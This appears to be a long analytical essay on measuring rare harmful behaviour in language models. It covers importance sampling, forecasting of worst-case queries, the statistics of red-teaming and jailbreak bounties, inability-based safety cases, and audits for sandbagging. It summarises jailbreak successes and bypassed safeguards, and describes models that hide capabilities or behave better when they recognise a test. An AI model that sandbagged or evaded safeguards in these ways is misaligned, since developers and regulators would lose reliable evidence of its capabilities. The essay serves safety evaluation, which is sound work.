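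Suppose $p(x) = 10^{-4}$ and the less safe version answers harmfully half the time. Among 500 of its answers, about 250 are harmful, with an average importance weight of about $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Adding up those weights and dividing by 500 gives $10^{-4}$. A tester who took 500 answers directly from the target would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

For most of the harmful requests, 1,000 answers from the proposal gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the target. Angell and colleagues also tested harmless but leading questions, looking for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts. For these questions, 500 answers from the proposal were enough, compared with 10,000 from the target.

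These comparisons leave out every request for which 10,000 direct samples produced no harmful answer. The smallest probability they can check is therefore $10^{-4}$, and only roughly, since one harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any probability from $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$. The paper also reports much smaller estimates but does not verify them. For a request about demeaning someone because of their gender, it gives $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Since a model sampling at temperature 1.0 gives almost every text a nonzero probability, the zero presumably means that none of the answers sampled from the proposal was harmful.

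Across 25 ordinary rewordings of that request, the highest estimate was 0.0015 for Phi-4, more than eight orders of magnitude above the estimate for the original wording, and 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B. The highest of 25 noisy estimates will tend to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the effect by direct sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 answers from the target model to the original wording and 100 to the wording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

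The method requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues have tested it only on single questions to models that don't write out their reasoning, though they describe how to extend it to reasoning models and to conversations.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

Even an exact $p(x)$ for every tested prompt would leave open what happens with the far larger number of prompts that users send later. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a small test. They call $p(x)$ the elicitation probability of a query. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among $n$ queries. Jones and colleagues found that, for large $n$,

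$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) \approx c + d \log n$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest values in the test and read off the forecast for a larger $n$.

Under this rule, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor. Suppose that one test query in 100 exceeds $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and it goes on shrinking by a third at each step:

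| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | Measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

A model that looked safe in the test is thus likely to receive a query that elicits harmful output more than one time in 20. However, the forecast is sensitive to the value at 1,000 queries. If that value were a third as large, the forecast for a million queries would be a fifth as large.

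The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models. The Gumbel family gives a straight line, while the other two would bend it up or down.

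#### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology. They measured the probability that versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and their base models, would respond with one particular harmful sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, but it doesn't include responses that give the same information in other words.

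Forecasts of the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, made from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method fits a line to the ten highest test scores, and its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72%.

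The average error over all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of them were off by at most a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

Other tests gave smaller errors. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. When the highest elicitation probability rose from below 0.5 in the test to above 0.5 in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. In another, they varied a model's standing instructions and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average and too low about a quarter of the time.

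They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across all $n$ queries, which is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p(x_i))$. This chance can be high even when every $p(x_i)$ is small, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

#### Forecasts from estimated harm probabilities

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a cheaper way to measure the probability of any harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues took this step. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

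$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

When one query in 1,000 exceeds $\tau$, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and found that the estimate closely predicted the worst cases in the other 70%.

This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set. The larger set was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one. If the split was random over all the rewordings, as the description suggests, nearly all of the 309 original requests had rewordings in both sets, so the "unseen" queries were mostly new phrasings of requests already represented in the smaller set. Angell and colleagues also used the observed shares directly, without fitting a tail, so their forecast is zero for any level above the highest estimate in the smaller set.

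### Why an unbiased estimate is not a ceiling

Importance-sampling estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are correct on average over many repetitions. A single estimate can still be far too low in almost every repetition. Suppose that a model gives two kinds of harmful answer to a prompt, and that within each kind all the answers have the same importance weight:

| Kind of harmful answer | Chance from the target | Chance from the proposal | Importance weight |
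|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.00009 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |

The true harm probability is $10^{-4}$, and 90% of it comes from unfamiliar answers. In 95% of repetitions, 500 samples from the proposal contain no unfamiliar answer, and the estimate is about $10^{-5}$, a tenth of the true value. In nearly all the rest, one unfamiliar answer appears and raises the estimate to 0.0018, 18 times the true value. The average estimate over all repetitions equals the true probability.

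As with sampled upper bounds, nothing in a typical run shows that the estimate is too low. The usual standard error is about $4.5 \times 10^{-7}$, but the true value lies 200 standard errors above the estimate. Running the procedure ten times helps little, because there is a 61% chance that all ten runs miss the unfamiliar kind.

Parulekar and Liu found a similar pattern in experiments on small but real models. They ran multilevel splitting and QLD five times on each of 264 targets. The five estimates for a target nearly always agreed closely, but many were far from the true value. Differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the error. The standard checks on the random steps in multilevel splitting also looked normal for runs whose final estimates were far too low. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

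Angell and colleagues' design limits the importance weights, as a certificate requires, but the limit is too high to give a useful bound. Suppose the target supplies half of each token's probability for the first ten tokens and all of it after that. Then no weight can exceed $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. But a kind of answer that the proposal produces with probability 0.006 has a 5% chance of not appearing in 500 samples, and with a weight of 1,024 its probability under the target could be as high as 1. Even a limit of 2 would give a ceiling no lower than sampling directly from the target does, as with the half-and-half proposal discussed earlier.

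The estimates still give lower bounds, by the one-twentieth rule. An estimate of 0.001 certifies that the harm probability is at least 0.00005, provided the samples were not used to choose the proposal.

### What a fitted tail leaves out

Turning a forecast for the most dangerous query into an upper bound requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution. If a tester evaluates 900 queries and users then send 90,000 from the same distribution, the chance that the highest elicitation probability is among the new ones is 90,000/90,900, or 99%. Without a tail assumption, the tester can certify with 95% confidence that at most 0.33% of queries exceed the highest value in the test. That still allows about 300 such queries among the 90,000, and it doesn't limit how far they exceed that value. The forecast sets that limit by extending a straight line fitted to ten points, which are weak evidence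 that the trend stays linear beyond them.

The forecasts also assume that the distribution of queries stays the same. If the most dangerous queries become ten times as common, the forecast for $n$ queries can be replaced with the old forecast for $10n$, which in the example above raises the figure for 100,000 queries from 0.017 to 0.065. But if users begin to share a new kind of attack, the ten highest values in the old test contain no information about it, and the fit will look as good as before. A certificate from random sampling is also limited to the distribution that was sampled, but it does not depend on the shape of the tail.

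Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that they did not study such shifts. They suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic to track changes in use. They tested forecasts only up to 90,000 queries for the highest elicitation probability and 500,000 for the chance of any harmful output, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require billions of queries.

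### When an estimate is more useful than a bound

Estimates are useful because a valid upper bound can be too loose to guide a decision. Suppose two models have harm probabilities of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-8}$. At a million queries a day, the first produces about 100 harmful answers a day and the second produces about one every 100 days. A tester who draws 500 answers from each will most likely see no harm and certify the same upper bound for both, 0.006, which would allow 6,000 harmful answers a day. Importance sampling with the same number of answers could probably tell them apart. A developer who is choosing between safeguards, or deciding which prompts to investigate, needs that comparison more than a guarantee.

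Certifying a ceiling of $10^{-6}$ separately for each of 313 requests would take about 940 million answers, even without a correction for multiple tests. Angell and colleagues' method would need about 160,000, at 500 per request, though nobody has checked its accuracy at that level.

An estimate can support a decision in this way only if its typical error is known. The record of Jones and colleagues is a start, because it shows how often forecasts missed and by how much. If a developer had multiplied each of the main forecasts by ten and used the results as upper bounds, up to 28% of those bounds could have been too low. A larger multiplier would fail less often, but the past failure rate applies to a new topic or model only if it resembles the earlier ones. For the smallest probabilities, there is hardly any record. Testers can check estimates against direct samples down to perhaps $10^{-5}$.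 Below that, they have to assume that the errors stay similar, unless the model is small enough to run billions of times.

Developers can report an estimate and bounds together. If 500 answers from the proposal give an estimate of $10^{-4}$ and 500 from the target contain no harm, the harm probability is between $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and 0.006 with at least 90% confidence. The best guess is $10^{-4}$.

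## What red-teaming results prove

Random sampling covers prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, but attackers search for prompts that work. Red teams are groups of people or automated systems that imitate attackers by trying to make a model misbehave, usually so that the developer can fix the weaknesses first. A repeatable success proves that the behaviour is possible, while a failure supports an upper bound only on what searchers with similar skill, access, money and time would find.

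### When the search finds something

A hazardous answer proves a lower bound on the system's hazardous behaviour, and later tests that find nothing hazardous cannot overturn that bound as long as the system stays the same. The red team must still show that the answer was harmful. This is harder after a long search, because the team keeps the most harmful-looking of many answers, including any that the judge wrongly flagged.

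In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One attack, which relied on translation, succeeded in 96% of cases according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers just translated the request back into English.

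Even a harmful answer may not help anyone do harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. These exercises rarely measure whether a person could use the content, or what the same person could have done with a search engine.

### What a clean result is worth

Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low. Red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources, and their results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, how many rounds they attack for and which tools the model can use. Kaur (2026) replies in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that calling safety tests worthless would be an overcorrection, because one can calculate how much a clean result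 should change a reader's mind.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about the average harm probability on a test. One says that it is $p$, and the other that it is some fraction $r$ of $p$. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher value by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. If $p = 0.01$ and $r = 0.5$, the two possible harm probabilities are 1% and 0.5%, and each clean prompt multiplies the odds of the higher one by $0.99/0.995 \approx 0.99497$. Halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts ($\ln 0.5/\ln 0.99497$, rounded up), and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. A clean run on the 520 requests in AdvBench divides the odds by 13.7, so a reader who began at even odds would give the higher value a probability of about 7%.

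When $p$ is small, dividing the odds by a factor $F$ takes about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln F}{p\,(1-r)}$$

prompts. Rarer harm therefore needs proportionally more of them. With 100,000 prompts and $r = 0.5$, a clean run can halve the odds only if $p$ is at least $\ln 2/50{,}000 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-5}$. Kaur argues that below such a limit developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and find other kinds of evidence.

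How large the factor must be depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs evidence that divides those odds by 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if the higher value is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

If exactly one of the $n$ answers is harmful, the likelihood ratio becomes

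$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1}$$

Setting the strength of the two results equal gives a crossing point at

$$p \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and $r = 0.5$. Kaur concludes that a clean sheet is the stronger evidence above this value and a single failure is the stronger below it. The algebra is correct, but the two results do not always point in opposite directions:

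| Higher value (the lower is half of it) | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower value | 6.8 to 1 for the lower value |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower value | 1.8 to 1 for the lower value |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower value | 1.5 to 1 for the higher value |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower value | 1.9 to 1 for the higher value |

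A model with a harm probability of 1% would give about five harmful answers in 520, so a single harmful answer suggests that the lower value is right. The same holds for any higher value above about 0.27%. One harmful answer counts against the model, but less strongly than none would count in its favour, only when the higher value is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

The choice of two fixed hypotheses also limits what a harmful answer can show. Both hypotheses allow some harm, so one harmful answer can never multiply the odds by more than $1/r$, or 2 in this example. If the safer hypothesis is instead that the model cannot produce the behaviour at all, one verified harmful answer refutes it, no matter how many other prompts produced harmless answers. Kaur treats whether the model can produce the behaviour at all as a separate question, but it is the more important one for a hazard where a single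 success could be catastrophic.

The likelihood ratio also shows only which of the two values fits better, and both may be wrong. The zero-count ceiling of 0.57% for the same clean run doesn't require a pair of hypotheses, but it does require the prompts to be independent. Benchmark prompts are often correlated because they come from a few templates. Kaur estimates that 520 prompts, in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. A clean run of 153 independent prompts is just enough to halve the odds in the 1% case.

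### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied the same reasoning to eight widely used suites, using each suite's number of prompts and assumed harm probabilities. If one model's harm probability is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with XSTest (250 prompts) to 59% with a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. The chance is 23% with AdvBench and 19% with HarmBench. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

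Setting an upper bound on one model's harm probability is easier than comparing two models. Seven of the eight suites are large enough that a model with a harm probability of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of completing the suite without a harmful response. None is large enough to achieve this for a harm probability of 0.1%. A model at that level would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on even 2,100 questions 12% of the time.

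These figures measure size, not quality. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless and are meant to identify models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But most of those users were not attackers, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to use for comparison.

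Developers could report more of the counts behind their harm rates without extra effort. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

### Searches that adapt to the model

A skilled red team changes its approach after every answer, so the harm probability of a fixed list of prompts no longer describes the test. Kaur replaces it with two numbers. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the whole search succeeds if the model is unsafe, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptable. A failed search then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

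$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one failed search divides the odds by 9. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do as much in a comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.85$, the failed search divides the odds by only 1.5, and if both are 0.9 it leaves them unchanged. (These are invented values, not measurements.)

A search can succeed on an acceptable model. For example, the refusal-phrase judge would count the translation attack as a success against any model that translated the text politely. When such an attack fails, the reason might be a quirk of wording, so the failure is no evidence of safety. Therefore, even if a red team had a high success rate in earlier tests, its failure is informative only if it also fails on models known to be acceptable.

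Kaur stresses that an adaptive search is a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer. A second trial must start again with a different person or a new random seed, and without any information from the first. Even separate teams may have the same blind spot. If one unsafe model in 20 has a weakness that no known method can find, failed searches can reduce the odds that a model is unsafe by at most a factor of 20, however many teams run them.

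A developer can estimate $q_1$ by giving the red team a model known to be unsafe and measuring how often the team succeeds. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the red team's success rate. The estimate will be too high if the target model, unlike the model used for the estimate, recognises that it is being tested and behaves better.

### How success grows with effort

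The simplest way to try harder is to repeat the request, since a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 60% chance of at least one success after 90 independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. With one answer per request, no judge counted any answer as a success. With 100 answers per request at an ordinary temperature, the stricter language-model judge counted at least one success on half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so the true share may be lower, but the much larger repeated-sampling experiments of Angell and colleagues also found more successes with more attempts.

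Unequal budgets can also reverse a comparison. On another model, Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack beat a second by 32 percentage points, but lost by 50 points when they gave both the same maximum number of answers. This change also cut the first attack's separate searches from five to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

Researchers disagree about how attack success grows with the number of attempts. Earlier work reported that it follows a power law, and later work reported that the power law gives way to exponential growth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both findings and attributes the apparent change to the limited size of the datasets. Some researchers extrapolate from a hundred attempts to a thousand, and their estimates depend on how success grows.

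A flat stretch of the curve is especially easy to misread. Imagine a test in which half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half 0.01% of the time:

| Attempts per request | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50% |
| 500 | 52% |
| 50,000 | 99.7% |

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated attack that refines its prompts step by step. The first step produced 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5, and by the third step the yield had fallen sharply. The study interprets this as a sign that the models' deeper refusals are stable. The drop is good evidence that more steps of the same attack would add little, but weak evidence about other attacks. The most effective attack on the newer Fable 5.1 did not refine its prompts.

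Changing the attack method can matter far more than repeating it. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) got harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% with a single reusable technique (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). Multi-turn conversation also helps attackers. Constantin (2026) reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88% (*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*).

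Public contests combine all these kinds of effort. Gray Swan, a security company, pays people to break models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a version with $300,000 in prizes. In an earlier contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News* (March 2026). For the November 2026 contest, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives success rates per attempt from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The lower figure is an average over all contestants' attempts, so it is not an upper bound on the success rate the best contestant could achieve.

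### Bounties for breaking safeguards

Some developers offer rewards for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such tests of filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000, and nobody found a strategy that worked on all ten questions. In the second, a week-long public demo with eight questions, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

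If every hour of searching is equally likely to succeed, these results give upper bounds on the rate of discovery. The same calculation applies to a bounty for Fable 5. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, reports that Anthropic said more than 1,000 hours of outside testing before the launch produced no universal jailbreak.

| Test | Hours | Successes | 95% ceiling on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
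| Prototype filters | 3,000 | 0 universal | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Public demo | 3,700 | 1 universal | 1 per 780 hours |
| Public demo | 3,700 | 4 of any kind | 1 per 400 hours |
| Fable 5 | 1,000 | 0 universal | 1 per 330 hours |

Even if the true rates are below these upper bounds, a model could still be broken soon after launch. If a thousand people each spent ten hours on a new model, a rate of one discovery per 330 hours would produce about 30 discoveries, and one is enough if its finder shares it. The second test also makes the first less reassuring. At the demo's rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of searching would find nothing 44% of the time.

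The demo also casts doubt on the assumption that the rate is constant. All four successes came on the last two of the seven days. If success had been equally likely on every day, the chance of that would have been $(2/7)^4$, or 0.7%. Participants may have been learning, or trying harder after Anthropic announced a cash prize on the third day. If the demo had ended after five days, it would have recorded no successes.

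The demo's conditions favoured attackers in some ways and defenders in others. Anthropic notes that participants had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, which real attackers lack. It also notes that it left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in practice it could update them after an attack. But a state-backed group might search for much longer than a week and would have no reason to report what it found.

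The definition of success matters as much as the number of hours spent red-teaming. The programmer Simon Willison objected to the first bounty because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a broader definition, counting an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight questions. The results for Fable 5 show how much a narrow definition can leave out. *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way to unlock Fable 5's restricted cyber capabilities within days of its release. A competing bounty programme claimed eleven earlier bypasses in 0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*. Anthropic denied that another claimed jailbreak was real,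 according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. These reports don't disprove the bounty result, since the bypasses may not be universal.

Red-teaming results also depend on the testers' access. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, often within hours, but OpenAI had given the institute's testers access that ordinary users lack. OpenAI then worked to block those jailbreaks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Later that month, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably breaking four models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible, because the testers had different access and OpenAI had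 changed the safeguards in between.

Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on who searched, for how long and with what access, and on how likely such a jailbreak was beforehand. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reports that his team has broken every frontier model it has tested, although the attacks have become much harder. Suppose this record justifies odds of 50 to 1 in favour of a new system having a universal jailbreak. A failed search that divided those odds by 9 would still leave them above 5 to 1.

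## Capability limits in release decisions

Jailbreaks matter less if the model could not do serious harm even without its safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and one based on the system's lack of dangerous abilities is called an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early AI safety cases to rely on inability arguments, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were already relying mainly on them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

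### The inability argument

The argument usually goes like this:

1. Describe how the model could cause serious harm and which abilities that would take.
2. For each ability, choose test tasks that are easier than the real thing.
3. Elicit as hard as possible, with good prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training.
4. Observe that the model still fails.
5. Check that its scores fall short of the worrying level by a comfortable margin.
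6. Conclude that the model cannot do the hazardous task.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives, as an example conclusion, that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". This is a worst-case bound over every prompt, tool and training method, but the evidence for it comes from the few that people have tried.

Suppose that the model does have the hazardous ability. It could still fail the tests because they demand something that the real task does not (with probability $t$), because the elicitation was too weak ($e$), because it was sandbagging ($s$), or through bad luck. If none of the first three applies and each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $q$, then

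$$\Pr(\text{fails every attempt} \mid \text{capable}) \;\le\; t + e + s + (1-q)^n$$

If $t$ is 5%, $e$ is 10% and $s$ is 2% (all invented numbers), the total stays above 17% however many attempts the tester makes. With $q = 0.3$, twenty attempts reduce the last term to 0.08%. A reader who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the model is capable could still think there is a 15% chance after the test.

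The margin in step 5 is meant to cover abilities that testing failed to elicit, including those that only future methods would bring out. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even so, it is hard to rule out that later improvements in scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, will make AI systems dangerous. Developers therefore need a large margin, which becomes harder to maintain as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, so *Safety Cases* rates the argument as potentially strong but poor at scaling.

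### Are the test tasks really easier?

Step 2 assumes that any model capable of the real task would pass the tests. Testers usually judge difficulty by what people find hard, but AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

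The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* show the problem. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave two OpenAI models challenges on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty label | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the Easy challenges than on the Hard ones, so its 86% failure rate on the Easy set did not mean that harder challenges were out of reach. The zeros in the last row are better evidence of a limit, at least for the elicitation that Irregular used.

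A model that fails at a task alone may still help a person succeed at it. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want experiments that compare people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They define uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. For ethical reasons, these experiments must use harmless stand-ins for the hazardous task, and performance on a stand-in does not always predict performance on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a stand-in if it explains more than about a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That may be enough for a forecast, but it might leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a lot for an upper bound.

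In small experiments, it is easy to mistake missing evidence for evidence of safety. Suppose that 2 of 20 novices complete a task with a search engine and 4 of 20 complete it with the model. The difference is not statistically significant, but the estimated uplift is twofold, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.4 to 9.7, so the data are compatible with a fivefold uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing in such cases, in which the developer sets a limit in advance and claims safety only if the data rule out an uplift above it.

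### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with openly available weights. Anyone can retrain such a model, and the developer cannot take it back. This rules out what *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* calls a control argument, in which a capable system is safe because nobody can modify it or steal its weights. OpenAI therefore needed evidence about what the models could do after an attacker retrained them.

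Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to produce that attacker's model themselves in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They started with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and added specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

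The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below the "High" level of its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

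| Tests | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four in-house biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on three |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar to o3 on average, about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | A slight gain within the margin of error, still below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

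Other ways of eliciting cyber ability, such as training on successful examples or letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. Repeated attempts would add more, and Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that 367 attempts per challenge would solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

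OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available from open models but would not substantially advance it. The results contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

That conclusion about added risk is better supported than a claim about absolute capability. The other open models had no malicious retraining, so the comparison probably understates their capability and overstates the risk gpt-oss adds. The absolute claim would be that gpt-oss is below "High" because the retrained model is below o3, which is itself below "High". The likely errors in this claim understate gpt-oss's capability. Better training could lift gpt-oss above o3, and o3's own rating depended on how well OpenAI had elicited its capabilities. The margin below "High" may also have been small, because OpenAI was already treating a more recent product, ChatGPT Agent,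 as "High" in biology.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the last, the total increase is 63%.

#### A ceiling or a higher floor?

The best result one team gets by retraining a model is a lower bound on what the weights can do, and it can be much higher than the bound from testing the released model. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

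The retrained model's score is an upper bound only if no attacker will elicit more than OpenAI did. This assumption is reasonable for novices, who, according to Wallace and colleagues, probably lack the expertise needed to assemble some of the training data. It is less reasonable for skilled groups in later years. Wallace and colleagues say they may have elicited less than was possible because their training sets were small and left out some skills, their scaffolding was simple, and they did not restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their flat cyber results suggest that more training of the same kind would gain little, but another method might still work. Because the weights are permanently public, the assumption must also hold for every method invented later.

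### Models that hide what they can do

Many of gpt-oss's failures on the cyber tests came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of ability, and nothing in their results suggests otherwise. But a model that was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) could fail in the same ways. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

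Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, measured how well testers can detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests and the other three were honest. The red team could also give any of the five harmless quirks to cause false alarms. A password restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which proved that they had the ability. A blue team of similar size, without the password, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

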